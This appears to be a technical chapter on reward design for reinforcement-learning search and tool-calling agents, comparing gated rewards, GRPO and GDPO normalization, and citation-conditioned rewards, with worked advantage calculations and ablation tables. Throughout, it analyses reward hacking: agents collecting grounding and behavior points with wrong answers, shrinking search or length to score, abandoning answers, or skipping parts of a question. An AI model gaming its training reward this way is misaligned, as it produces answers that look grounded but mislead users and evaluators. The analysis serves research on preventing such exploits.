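Suppose someone asks which club Harbour's top scorer previously played for. The agent needs one search to find the player's name and another to find their career history. If it searches once, finds a report of a match between Harbour and Mill, and answers "Mill", it receives the full grounding reward. The cost penalty is very small, and there is none for redundancy or syntax. If the answer is wrong, the agent loses only the F1 reward.

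### From step 500 to the collapse

| Step | Training score | Held-out exact match | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one query |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Bad | Outputs grew until the length limit cut them off |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Bad | Length limit had been doubled |

The figures for step 1,000 suggest that the model learned to search little, although Verma writes that it learned to search a lot because busy behavior earned points. It made about one query per question and took nearly all its answers from the results, like the agent that answered "Mill". A single search takes little work and is never redundant, but it is rarely enough for questions that combine several facts.

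Some of the fall in exact match may be due to wording. The grounding reward favors words copied from a passage, and an agent that copies a whole phrase can include the right answer and still fail an exact match. Verma traced much of a later shortfall on the Natural Questions dataset to such answers, which had the right evidence but imprecise final wording. Held-out F1 at steps 500 and 1,000 would show how much of the fall came from worse answers rather than wording.

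The falling accuracy and the collapse may have had different causes, though Verma treats them as a single failure. Accuracy had already dropped by step 1,000, while the training score was still healthy. The training score then collapsed at step 1,302, which we wouldn't expect if the model were simply exploiting its reward. The second collapse shows that the length limit wasn't the root cause. Verma concludes that the reward was, but unstable training could also explain both collapses. And if the second run resumed from a checkpoint just before the first collapse, the model may already have been damaged.

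### How the sum can discourage searching

The gradual decline is easier to explain. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the question about Harbour's top scorer. Two of them search once and answer "Mill", and their behavior terms add up to 0.4. The other two search three times, and the penalty for the extra searches lowers their behavior terms to 0. The table gives the GRPO advantages, first when all four answers are wrong and then when one of the longer attempts is right. The gated reward, Verma's remedy, switches off the behavior terms when F1 is 0.

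| Answers | Reward | One search, wrong (two attempts) | Three searches, wrong | Three searches, fourth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Plain sum | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All wrong | Gated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth right | Plain sum | −0.14 | −1.26 | +1.54 |
| Fourth right | Gated | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

When every answer in a group is wrong, the plain sum trains the agent to search less. An agent that gets only about a quarter of questions right will have many such groups, most often on the hard questions that need more searching. Even when one attempt succeeds, the plain sum penalizes the other long attempt far more than the short ones.

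Verma argues that changing the weights would not remove the problem, because the model could still earn the behavior points without a right answer. The arithmetic supports this for groups in which every answer is wrong. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, making the behavior terms ten times smaller would leave the first row unchanged. But Verma had dropped that division in earlier training of this agent, following a variant called Dr. GRPO. If the later runs also left it out, smaller weights would have reduced the pressure to stop searching.

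### The correctness gate

The remedy multiplies the behavior terms by a factor that depends on the answer. With A for their weighted total (grounding minus the three penalties), the reward is

R = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·A

where σ is the logistic function introduced earlier. The factor F1·σ(F1) is 0 for an answer with no correct words, 0.311 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.731 for a perfect answer. The next table compares an agent that behaves well (A = 0.4) with one that behaves badly (A = −0.6).

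| Answer | Plain sum, good behavior | Plain sum, bad behavior | Gated, good behavior | Gated, bad behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (F1 = 0) | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Half right (F1 = 0.5) | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Right (F1 = 1) | 1.40 | 0.40 | 1.29 | 0.56 |

Under the plain sum, a well-behaved wrong answer ties with a badly behaved right one. The gate removes this tie by scoring a wrong answer below all the others. But a well-behaved half-right answer still scores higher than a badly behaved right one (0.62 against 0.56), so a more correct answer doesn't always earn more reward.

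The gate also relies on F1 to detect wrong answers. The earlier football answer with one wrong number had an F1 of 0.86. Its gate factor would be about 0.60, so it would still get more than four fifths of the behavior credit a right answer gets.

If a model's answers nearly always have an F1 of 0, Verma advises starting with SFT, partial credit or easier questions because of the cold-start problem described earlier.

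### Does the gate have to be smooth?

The training does not need a differentiable reward. Verma mistakenly prefers this gate to a hard one on the grounds that it keeps the reward differentiable and so makes the updates stable. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) gives the GRPO objective, in which the reward is only a number used to compute the advantage. The trainer differentiates the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote, not the reward. F1 has no useful derivative in any case, because it comes from counting words. The models in the earlier cases were trained with hard format gates and without a differentiable reward.

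A smooth gate does offer graded credit. If a hard gate opened only for perfect answers, two half-right answers would get the same reward regardless of how the agent behaved. With the smooth gate, the answer produced with better behavior scores higher. F1 gives partial credit, so the first term of the reward already provides a signal for an answer that is almost right, contrary to Verma's further claim that a hard gate gives such an answer none.

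Most of the gate's gradual opening comes from F1, because the logistic function rises only from 0.5 to 0.73 as its input goes from 0 to 1. With the published gate, an answer with an F1 of 0.5 gets 43% of the behavior credit that a perfect answer would. Multiplying by F1 alone would make it 50%.

### Penalties that disappear when the answer is wrong

The gate multiplies the penalties as well as the grounding reward. An attempt with an F1 of 0 therefore scores 0 whether it made one clean search or ten malformed ones. The model learns nothing about syntax or wasted searches from its wrong answers.

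The weights still matter under the gate because a perfect answer can score below 0, less than a wrong one, if the penalties exceed the grounding reward by more than 1.37. Verma describes the grounding reward as bounded but doesn't say whether the penalties are, and a penalty that counts searches without a cap could grow that large.

In a later chapter on form-filling tasks, Verma recommends always applying the penalties for invalid actions and loops and the rewards for valid tool calls, but counting efficiency rewards only after success or verified progress. For the search agent, this would move the action and redundancy penalties outside the gate and leave grounding and cost inside it. But an even later chapter, on combining rewards, repeats the original formula with every penalty gated.

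Other search agents support the later advice. *DeepResearcher* (2025) gives an output in the wrong format −1 and any other output its F1, so a badly formatted output always scores lower than a well-formatted one. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), an agent trained on F1 alone gradually stopped answering, because a missing answer and a wrong one both scored 0. Small penalties for leaving out a search or an answer made training stable, and the agent then outperformed one trained on exact match. Verma's gate would cancel the penalty for a missing answer, because a missing answer has an F1 of 0.

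Gating the cost penalty makes more sense. On a question the agent can't yet answer, extra searches don't lower the reward, so the agent gains nothing by stopping early. Verma's best gated agent eventually made 2.5 queries per question on MuSiQue, compared with about one under the plain sum at step 1,000. The agents also differed in other ways, so the gate may not explain the difference. Penalties that always apply risk discouraging searches, because an agent that never searches makes no malformed or repeated calls. The penalty for leaving out a search would counter this.

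### What the ablations support

Verma tested parts of the design by removing or changing them, and says which tests were unfinished. One part is Clip-Cov, which changes the training loss to limit updates on the tokens that most reduce the variety of the model's outputs.

| Change to the gated design | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F1 only | Stopped at about step 600 | Collapsed, with excessive tool calls |
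| Plain sum, no gate | Finished | Survived but did worse |
| Constant gate | Finished | Worst of the first four tests |
| No Clip-Cov | Finished | Survived, with erratic accuracy |
| No grounding reward | Ran out of memory at about step 618 | Inconclusive |
| No cost penalty | Paused at about step 250 | Inconclusive |
| No redundancy penalty | Not yet run | None |

The most relevant comparison is with the run that had no gate. Verma concludes from it that the gate improves training quality but isn't needed to prevent collapse. This also casts doubt on the explanation of the collapse at step 1,302. If the ungated run used Clip-Cov, then training on a plain sum of rewards can avoid collapse with it, and the earlier collapse may have come from the loss of variety that Clip-Cov is designed to prevent.

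The result for the constant gate is hard to interpret. If the gate's factor is the same for every answer, the reward is a plain sum with different weights on the behavior terms. Yet one plain sum survived and the other did worst. Either the weights matter more than Verma allows, or separate runs differ a lot by chance. The table has verdicts but no scores, so we can't tell how large the differences were. Verma also made four attempts at normalizing each component separately, an idea NVIDIA tested in more depth, and none did better than the gate.

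Verma attributes the failure of F1 alone to a lack of variation in the reward. When every answer in a group has the same F1, the model can't learn from F1, but grounding or cost may still vary. This explanation holds when the components are simply added together. However, the gate switches off the other components when every answer in a group has an F1 of 0, so the model learns no more from those groups than it would with F1 alone. The extra components can help only on questions that the model already gets at least partly right.

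Other teams' results with F1 alone are mixed. The agent in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* also collapsed, but by giving no answers, while Verma's made too many tool calls. Jayadas and colleagues trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on each of three rewards, using three random seeds per reward, and the agents trained on F1 alone did not collapse. The runs lasted about 180 to 310 steps, so a failure as late as Verma's might not have appeared. They consider the trigger for the collapse an open question. Their clearest result is that the agents trained on exact match did worst for every seed, even when scored by exact match.

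### The final scores

Verma compares the finished agent with two sizes of Search-R1. The figures are exact-match percentages.

| Dataset | Verma's agent (4B) | Search-R1 (3B) | Search-R1 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 58.7 | 63.8 |
| HotpotQA | 30.3 | 28.4 | 43.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.0 | 27.3 | 38.2 |
| Natural Questions | 33.3 | 40.6 | 48.0 |
| PopQA | 18.5 | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| MuSiQue | 0.0 | 4.9 | 19.6 |
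| Average | 28.2 | 33.9 | 43.1 |

The agent beat the smaller Search-R1 on two datasets, and Verma credits the gated reward with those wins. But the scores for TriviaQA and Natural Questions match, to the decimal, those reported in an earlier chapter for a run that tested a better description of the search tool. That run continued from step 2,000 to step 2,650 and seems to predate the five-part reward. If the table reuses that run's scores, these two results are not evidence of the gate's effect.

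The test sets also seem to have been small. The scores of 61.1% and 33.3% match 22 and 12 correct answers out of 36, and Verma says early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset. Those scores could not come from 500 questions, because each would then be a multiple of 0.2%. On a set of 36, the 2.4-point lead on TriviaQA is less than one question.

The best agent, which Verma calls v5, combined the gate with Clip-Cov. At step 750 it scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, again on about 36 questions each. With 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. In a later evaluation, also with 500 questions per dataset, it scored 44.0% on TriviaQA. Its average over all datasets was 23.1% in that evaluation, compared with 30.8% in the first large one.

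The gap is too large to be chance, because averages over so many questions should agree to within a point or two. Verma suggests that the evaluations differed in the questions, the tool description, how answers were extracted, the checkpoint or the search index, but leaves the conflict unresolved. Because v5 ranked first among its variants in both evaluations, Verma treats the ranking as supported and the average as unknown.

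Two evaluations of v5 differ by 7.7 points, which is more than the 6.9 points that accuracy fell between steps 500 and 1,000. The fall is therefore good evidence of a real decline only if both checkpoints were scored with the same evaluation. If that evaluation used six datasets of about 36 questions each, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, and the fall could be partly due to chance.

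### Checking a rising reward

Verma's main rule is never to choose a checkpoint or stop a run based on the training score alone. When the reward rises while held-out accuracy falls, the engineer should stop and examine the reward. In Verma's runs, the measured scores trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so a brief dip means little, but the decline between steps 500 and 1,000 lasted long enough to act on.

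The check has to be large enough to detect the change. For a score near 50%, Verma gives these margins of error at 95% confidence:

| Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

Testing on more questions measures one trained model more precisely, but it doesn't show whether the same reward would do as well in another run. Verma estimates that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of about 5 points. On that estimate, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two rewards takes about 16 runs of each, and a 2-point difference about 99. Each variant in the ablations probably ran only once, in which case the ablations can reveal a dramatic failure but can't rank the remaining variants. Jayadas and colleagues ran only three seeds per reward, but they tested each checkpoint on 51,713 questions,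 and the same reward came last every time.

It also helps to log each component separately, as Verma recommends. At step 1,000, a training score of 0.50 could have come from good answers or from good grounding with poor answers. A separate F1 curve would have helped tell these cases apart without extra test questions. It would not have replaced the held-out test, because a model can improve on its training questions while getting worse on new ones.

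## NVIDIA's experiments: changing the weights or making one reward conditional on another

Verma's search agent earned reward for easy behavior while its answers got worse. An engineer can respond by lowering the weight on the easy reward or by giving it only when the answer is right. The GDPO paper, by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, compares the two remedies on math problems with a length limit. It also changes the way GRPO combines rewards, and this affected how well each remedy worked.

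### Totals that hide their parts

Their case against summing starts with two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, so that each rollout totals 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1. If they are 0 and 2, the advantages are again −1 and +1, although the second rollout now beats the first on both rewards. (The paper prints 0.71 instead of 1 because it computes the standard deviation slightly differently.)

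With only two rollouts, GRPO still favors the better one, but the size of the update doesn't reflect how much better it is. In larger groups, summing the rewards also obscures which reward a rollout earned. A right answer in bad format and a wrong answer in good format both total 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Unequal weights would give them different totals.

Liu and colleagues give an example with three rollouts that each have a total reward of 1, where the first two earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They say that normalizing each reward separately avoids this, but in this example it also gives zero, because the first reward normalizes to +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 and the second to the exact opposite. The claim can hold with three rewards. If two of four rollouts earn only the first reward, one earns only the second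 and one earns only the third, separate normalization gives −0.15 to the first two and +0.15 to the others, because a rarer reward counts for more.

### Normalizing before adding

GDPO first normalizes each reward within the group, then applies the weights and adds:

Aᵢ = w₁·(r₁ᵢ − mean(r₁)) / std(r₁) + w₂·(r₂ᵢ − mean(r₂)) / std(r₂) + …

It then normalizes these sums over the whole batch of questions. In the two-rollout example, totals of 0 and 1 now give ±1 before batch normalization, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±2.

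The four rollouts in the earlier football table show how this affects the weights. They had answer scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, faithfulness scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, and perfect citation validity. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, GDPO's sums are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so faithfulness has half the influence of the answer, as its weight suggests. Under GRPO, it had two fifths of the answer's influence. If the faithfulness scores had been 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, its influence would have fallen to a tenth of the answer's under GRPO but stayed at half under GDPO. Validity still contributes nothing under GDPO because all four rollouts have the same validity score.

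The batch step keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. Without it, some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* works out a side effect of the step for a single reward. If the reward varies in only M of a batch's B groups, the step multiplies those groups' advantages by √(B/M), which doubles them when M is a quarter of B.

### Tool calling without any correct format

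NVIDIA first tested the methods on tool calling, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. The correctness reward compares the names of the tools and the parameters with a reference. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen 2.5 on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question and five runs per method. The table gives averages on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test.

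| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3B | None | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

When GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, all five runs ended with no correctly formatted outputs, which was worse than the untrained model. The correctness reward still rose about as high as it did under GDPO, so the scorer could evidently read tool calls in outputs with the wrong structure.

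Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. The division doesn't change the balance between rewards within a group, so the cause is probably the balance between groups. Suppose four rollouts make equally good tool calls and only one has the right format. That rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 with the division and +0.75 without it. In another group, correctness might range from −3 to 3, which gives advantages of ±3 without the division. Groups like the second then dominate training, and the model gets little training signal about format.

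A format gate would have removed the incentive for this outcome, because badly formatted outputs would have lost their correctness points. But the untrained 1.5B model got the format right less than 5% of the time, so under a gate about 82% of groups of four outputs would have contained none that were correctly formatted.

Later comparisons with GRPO are less favorable to GDPO. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used the same training data and a newer version of the leaderboard. GDPO beat GRPO with the 1.5B model (33.8% to 32.6%) but lost with the 3B model (35.6% to 36.3%). Hu and colleagues trained models to write code with a seven-part reward. The two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other at three smaller model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest, 7B. Separate normalization seems to help in some settings, but not reliably.

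### Lowering the weight on length

For the weight experiment, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on competition math. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and an answer of up to 4,000 tokens earned another 1. Before this training, the model correctly answered 55.4% of questions from AIME, a hard American school math competition, but 85.6% of its answers exceeded the token limit.

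Models learn to keep answers short much more easily than they learn to solve harder problems. With equal weights on length and correctness, a smaller model in the same experiments reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 updates, while its correctness fell at first. The researchers then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried four weights on length. They repeated these tests with a conditional length reward, which the model gets only if its answer is both short and right. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of AIME answers that were right, then the percentage over the length limit.

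| Weight on length | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

With the plain reward, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 produced a clear increase, and even then at least 95% of answers stayed within the limit. At every weight, the plain reward also left the model less accurate than before training.

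GRPO's normalization explains part of this, since it cancels the weight on length whenever all 16 answers to a question are wrong. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which agents received a small extra reward at every step. Changing that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range did not consistently change the size of the advantages, and training collapsed every time.

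That can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO applies the weights after normalizing and its sweep looks much the same. The reward itself also contributes. Suppose a model gets one question right 60% of the time with a long answer and 40% of the time with a short one. On a harder question, the rates are 20% and 5%. The table gives the average reward for each style, assuming that long answers always exceed the length limit.

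| Question | Weight | Plain: brief, long | Conditional: brief, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 | 1.40, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.25 | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.60 |
| Hard | 1 | 1.05, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.20 |
| Hard | 0.25 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.06, 0.20 |

Under the plain reward, the brief style earns more in every row. This happens whenever writing at length raises the probability of a correct answer by less than the weight on length. For example, if the model answers a question correctly less than a quarter of the time when it writes at length, a weight of 0.25 is enough for a short response to earn more on average, even if it is always wrong.

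Under the conditional reward, the brief style earns more reward on average only if it keeps a large enough share of the long style's accuracy. That share is one half at a weight of 1 and 80% at a weight of 0.25, on easy and hard questions alike. This consistency is probably why the weight's effect became more predictable. GRPO's and GDPO's normalization would change the exact shares.

### Did the condition beat the weight?

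With GDPO and equal weights, making the length reward conditional raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of over-length answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Average accuracy over five math tests rose from 68.8% to 70.4%. With the conditional reward, the model was more accurate than before training, and its answers were much shorter.

With GRPO, making the reward conditional worked no better than reducing its weight. The conditional reward at weight 1 and the plain reward at weight 0.25 both gave 53.3% on AIME, but 29.2% of answers ran over the limit with the conditional reward, compared with 4.9% with the plain one. Over the five tests, the plain reward was also slightly more accurate (68.8% to 68.3%).

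The evidence for conditioning therefore comes mostly from the GDPO runs. In those runs, the conditional reward at weight 1 beat the best plain setting by 3.0 points on AIME, which is less than one question on a 30-question exam, and by 1.1 points over the five tests. Liu and colleagues didn't try a plain weight below 0.25, and a weight of 0.1 might have given up some brevity for accuracy in the same way.

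The evidence that weights became predictable is also mixed. With GRPO, the share of over-length answers rose steadily from 29% to 51% as the weight fell. With GDPO, it jumped from 12% to 32% at the first reduction and then hardly changed, and accuracy was the same at weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

Another experiment measured how much reward goes to wrong answers under a plain sum. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) describes a model that earned one reward for solving problems and another for reasoning in the user's language. While the two were simply added, wrong answers received between 44% and 82% of the total reward, as their language quality rose to nearly 100%. A later phase rewarded language only when the answer was correct, but it continued the same run, so it isn't a clean comparison of the two ways of combining the rewards.

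### Which reward should depend on which

Under both NVIDIA's rule and a format gate, one reward counts only if another passes a threshold. In NVIDIA's math experiment, an easy reward (length) depends on a hard one (correctness), whereas a format gate makes the hard rewards depend on an easy one (format).

Making the length reward conditional on correctness stops a model from earning it without solving the problems. This doesn't enforce the length limit, because a correct answer that exceeds it still earns a reward of 1. A format gate stops a model from earning points for content that is unusable because of its format, but it doesn't enforce the quality of the content.

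The choice depends on whether the easy condition is a requirement or a preference. Valid JSON is a requirement because a program can't use broken JSON, while brevity is a preference because a correct proof of 4,100 tokens is still correct. Zeroing the reward of every long answer would treat brevity as a requirement and push the model to stay short even if its accuracy fell sharply. If format were treated as a preference and rewarded only when the answer was right, a weak model would get no help in learning it.

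Format isn't always the easier reward to learn, however. In the tool-calling runs by He and colleagues, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 updates, and most of the rise in the format reward came later. A gate would have withheld the correctness reward until the model had learned the format. This is another reason to teach the format through SFT before applying a gate.

A structural check can also work when its reward is simply added to the others. In NVIDIA's coding experiment, the model received a third reward for any program that ran without errors, even if its output was wrong. With GDPO, adding this reward cut the share of faulty programs on one test from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the share of test cases passed fell by an average of about 1.4 percentage points across four tests. The model evidently didn't fill its answers with programs that ran but did nothing, perhaps because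 it could already solve many of the problems.

### A rare format failure

With separate normalization, a single format failure in a group of G rollouts gets a format advantage of −√(G − 1), which is −2.65 in a group of eight and −3.87 in a group of 16. This follows from the standard deviation that *TRiMS* (2026) gives for a yes-or-no reward earned by k of G rollouts, √(k(G − k))/G. The size of the penalty cancels, so subtracting 1, as RSAT does, would have the same effect as subtracting 0.01, and only the weight that GDPO applies afterwards matters.

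How a broken output affects the others depends on whether it keeps its other scores. The table uses the earlier group of eight, with four outputs of quality 1.4 and four of quality 1.6, and assumes that one of the weaker outputs loses a bracket. It compares subtracting 1 from that output's total under GRPO with normalizing quality and format separately at equal weights. It leaves out GDPO's batch step.

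| Broken output's quality score | Method | Weaker valid output | Stronger valid output | Broken output | Gap between valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still 1.4 | GRPO | +0.07 | +0.59 | −2.57 | 0.53 |
| Still 1.4 | Separate | −0.62 | +1.38 | −3.65 | 2.00 |
| Set to 0 | GRPO | +0.24 | +0.48 | −2.63 | 0.24 |
| Set to 0 | Separate | +0.53 | +0.92 | −5.25 | 0.39 |

If the scorer can still judge the broken output's content, normalizing the rewards separately keeps the gap between valid outputs at 2.00, the same as when no output is broken. The weaker valid outputs keep a negative advantage.

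A hard gate removes most of this benefit. When it sets the other rewards to 0, a format failure affects the quality score as well as the format score, and it inflates the standard deviation of the quality scores just as it did that of the summed rewards. The invalid output is also penalized twice, or five times if quality consists of four separately normalized rewards. An engineer who wants both a hard gate and separate normalization could avoid this by computing the mean and standard deviation of the gated rewards over the valid outputs only.

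TRiMS reduces the influence of rare events by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. That helps when right answers are scarce in some groups and common in others, but it would increase the influence of a format failure that is rare everywhere. If 1% of outputs fail, the batch's standard deviation is about 0.1, and a single failure in a group of eight would get an advantage of −8.8 instead of −2.65.

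### Noise from rewards that the model has mastered

When every output passes the format check, GDPO has to normalize a format reward that doesn't vary. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on the small constant in the denominator to handle this case. The constant doesn't help with a graded score such as faithfulness, because even the small differences that remain between outputs are far larger than the constant. GDPO scales these differences up to full size in every group, while GRPO does so only when the other rewards are equal across the group.

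He and colleagues illustrate the danger with four rollouts. The model has nearly mastered one reward, and by chance the first rollout scores 0.05 below average on it and the second 0.05 above. Only the first rollout earns anything on the other reward, which the model is still learning. Separate normalization gives the first rollout +1.73 for its real success and −1.41 for the noise, or +0.32 in total. The second gets −0.58 and +1.41, or +0.84 in total, so it ranks higher. GRPO ranks the two correctly in this example, but He and colleagues also construct one in which noise makes GRPO rank rollouts incorrectly.

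Their method, SAW, recomputes the weights for every batch. Each reward's weight is proportional to its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient is 1 for a yes-or-no reward that half of the outputs earn, and about 0.1 for one that 99% earn. If these two rewards are used together and the second is the format reward, SAW multiplies the format advantage by about 0.18, so a lone format failure in a group of eight gets −0.48 instead of −2.65. If format failures become more common, the weight rises again.

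SAW's gains were small. In tool calling, it added 1.0 point to GRPO and 0.2 to GDPO with the 1.5B model, and 0.1 to GRPO and 1.0 to GDPO with the 3B model. In a summarization task scored out of 20, it added 0.6 to GRPO and 0.3 to GDPO. He and colleagues tested SAW with only two rewards at a time. A low coefficient also doesn't prove mastery, because a score can stop varying at a mediocre level. The correctness reward in their tool-calling runs levelled off early, yet the trained models answered only about a third of the test questions correctly.

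### Verma's four failed runs

Verma tried normalizing the five parts of the search reward separately, but this never beat the gated sum. Verma calls the method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization and distinguishes it from NVIDIA's method, although both start by normalizing each reward within the group.

| Run | Design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The five original rewards | Failed |
| G2 | Rewards for search strategy | Unstable, crashed |
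| G3 | Gated rewards for search strategy | No learning, ran out of memory at about step 213 |
| G4 | "Budgeted marginal utility" | No learning by about step 250 |

Verma considers this a clean negative result and attributes it to correlation among the rewards. An agent that searches well tends to answer well, ground its answers well and spend more on searches. According to Verma, the separately normalized rewards then conflict, and the model can improve on one only by appearing to get worse on another.

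The argument is only partly convincing. Answer quality and grounding rise together, so their advantages reinforce each other. Search cost conflicts with both, but it also does so in a plain sum. The parts of Hu and colleagues' coding reward were also strongly correlated by design, since a program must have valid syntax to compile, compile to run, and run to pass its tests. GDPO still did about as well as GRPO on that task.

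Verma's table suggests a simpler cause, which is that the other rewards dilute the F1 signal. Normalization scales a trivial difference in redundancy up to the size of the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Unless F1 has a much larger weight, correctness has only about as much influence as each of the other four rewards.

Gated penalties would make this worse. Suppose two of four attempts are right and well grounded, but each loses a little for cost, redundancy and a clumsy tool call. The other two are wrong, so the gate sets their grounding reward and penalties to 0. If each reward and penalty is normalized separately, the right attempts get +1 for F1 and +1 for grounding, but −1 for each of the three penalties. With equal weights, the right attempts total −1 and the wrong ones +1, so the model learns to avoid right answers. In the plain gated sum, the same penalties would have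 little effect. This normalization problem could have affected G3 if its gated rewards included penalties.

Verma also argues that the correctness gate had already solved the problem that separate normalization addresses. NVIDIA got its best math results with both the gate and separate normalization. Yu, Tong and colleagues (2026) also combined them in *ReCal*, which trained a 3B model to answer questions by deciding which larger models to consult. Besides the F1 reward, the model could earn bonuses for format, for getting useful information from the other models, for making few calls and for spreading its calls among them. These counted only if F1 exceeded a threshold. Because they were all bonuses rather than penalties, exceeding the threshold never lowered the reward for a right answer.

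ReCal's exact match averaged 48.1% over seven datasets. Without separate normalization, the average fell to 43.0%, and the number of calls spiked before the reward collapsed. Also removing the threshold lowered the average by only another 1.2 points, to 41.8%, so separate normalization mattered more than conditioning in this case. The 5.1-point drop is too large to be explained by which questions were among the roughly 3,100 tested, though two training runs can also differ by chance.

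The four failures show that separate normalization needs care with the weights and the sign of each reward. They are weaker evidence against the method in general, because one run crashed, another ran out of memory, and Verma describes no batch step, without which some of NVIDIA's runs also failed. The number of search turns per question was a useful warning sign, since it spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests saving a checkpoint when that number exceeds one and a half times its usual level.

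### Graded rewards and the choice of threshold

The NVIDIA experiments mostly used rewards with a few fixed values, while citation rewards are often graded. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) tested separate normalization on three graded rewards for image captions: accuracy, coverage of a reference caption and quality of language. The 3B model's score for correctness and completeness rose from 43.3 before training to 52.0. When the rewards were summed before normalizing, the score fell to 38.0.

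They also used a gate that applies only to the language reward, which counts only if the caption is between 0.5 and 2 times as long as the reference. The table shows the results of changing these limits. The arena score measures how often the captions win in direct comparison with others.

| Length limits | Correctness and completeness | Arena score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 43.3 | −34.0 | 131 |
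| 0 to 3 | 39.4 | −31.0 | 80 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 46.1 | −17.7 | 121 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 52.0 | −19.0 | 203 |
| 0.5 to 3 | 54.0 | −62.7 | 313 |

The lower limit mattered most. Without it, the model wrote very short captions, which are less likely to contain a mistake. Raising the lower limit from 0 to 0.5, with the upper limit at 3, increased the first score by almost 15 points. The run with summed rewards also produced short captions, with an average length of 96, so it may have failed for the same reason rather than because summing loses information.

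A looser upper limit made the captions more correct and complete but much less appealing in comparisons, so neither score alone would have been enough to choose a good threshold. The arena score is also noisy, since what appears to be the same configuration scored −12.0 in another of the paper's experiments.

In BalCapRL the threshold applies to length, which a program can measure exactly. A threshold on a graded quality score is riskier. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares multiplying the reward by a length factor with subtracting a length penalty only when the reward exceeds a threshold. The two methods are equivalent for yes-or-no rewards. With graded scores from a reward model, multiplication controlled length and kept the task reward as high as ordinary GRPO did, while the thresholded penalty scored lower at every threshold tested and made answers too short.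 Multiplication is therefore the safer default for a reward such as F1 or a judge's faithfulness score, although the experiments tested length penalties, not citations.

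## C-GRPO: citations rewarded only when the answer is right

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) train deep search agents, which answer hard questions by browsing the web for dozens of turns. Their method, Citation-aware GRPO (C-GRPO), rewards an agent's cited evidence only if its final answer is correct. In NVIDIA's experiments, the reward for brevity also depended on a correct answer.

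### From a question to a list of facts

The agent can search the web, open a page and search it for a keyword. It finishes with an explanation that cites web addresses, followed by a short answer. The training questions come from DeepDive, a public dataset built by following random paths through a network of facts and disguising the names found on them.

One question follows a chain from a fundraiser for three health organizations through a hospital, a city, a bus depot and a highway to a scenic road. The task is to name who took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent trained with a reward for the answer alone researched only the end of this chain. It considered Ottawa and St. Paul for the city, which was Kingston, Ontario, then gave up on that part. It still gave the correct answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, so it would receive the full reward.

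C-GRPO gives the agent a reason to research the rest of the question. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, which serve as the rubric. Placeholders stand for unnamed entities, as in "E1 raises money for three health organizations". After each attempt, each fact must pass three checks.

| Check | The fact counts only if | Shortcut it should block |
|---|---|---|
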